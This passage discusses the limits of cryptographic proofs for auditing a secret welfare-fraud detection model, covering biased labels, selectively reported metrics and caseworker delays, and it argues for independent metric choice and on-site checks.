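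An auditor can close that loophole by drawing the test cases at random after the supplier has committed to the model, but others would remain. If past investigators overlooked fraud in group A, the data would label some people who committed fraud as innocent, and the proof would rely on those labels. A supplier could also prove equal precision, which the system has, and omit false positive rates. And caseworkers might clear flagged applicants in group A within a day while leaving those in group B to wait, which no calculation on the model could detect.

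These examples support Paris and colleagues' warning, but the proofs are still useful. A proof can establish that a secret model produced a given result on given data, which a court or regulator would otherwise have to take on trust. Paris and colleagues want the field to develop rigorous checks that combine technical and non-technical methods. For the fraud system, that would mean having an independent body choose the metric and draw the sample, and having someone visit the office to see how long flagged applicants in each group wait.
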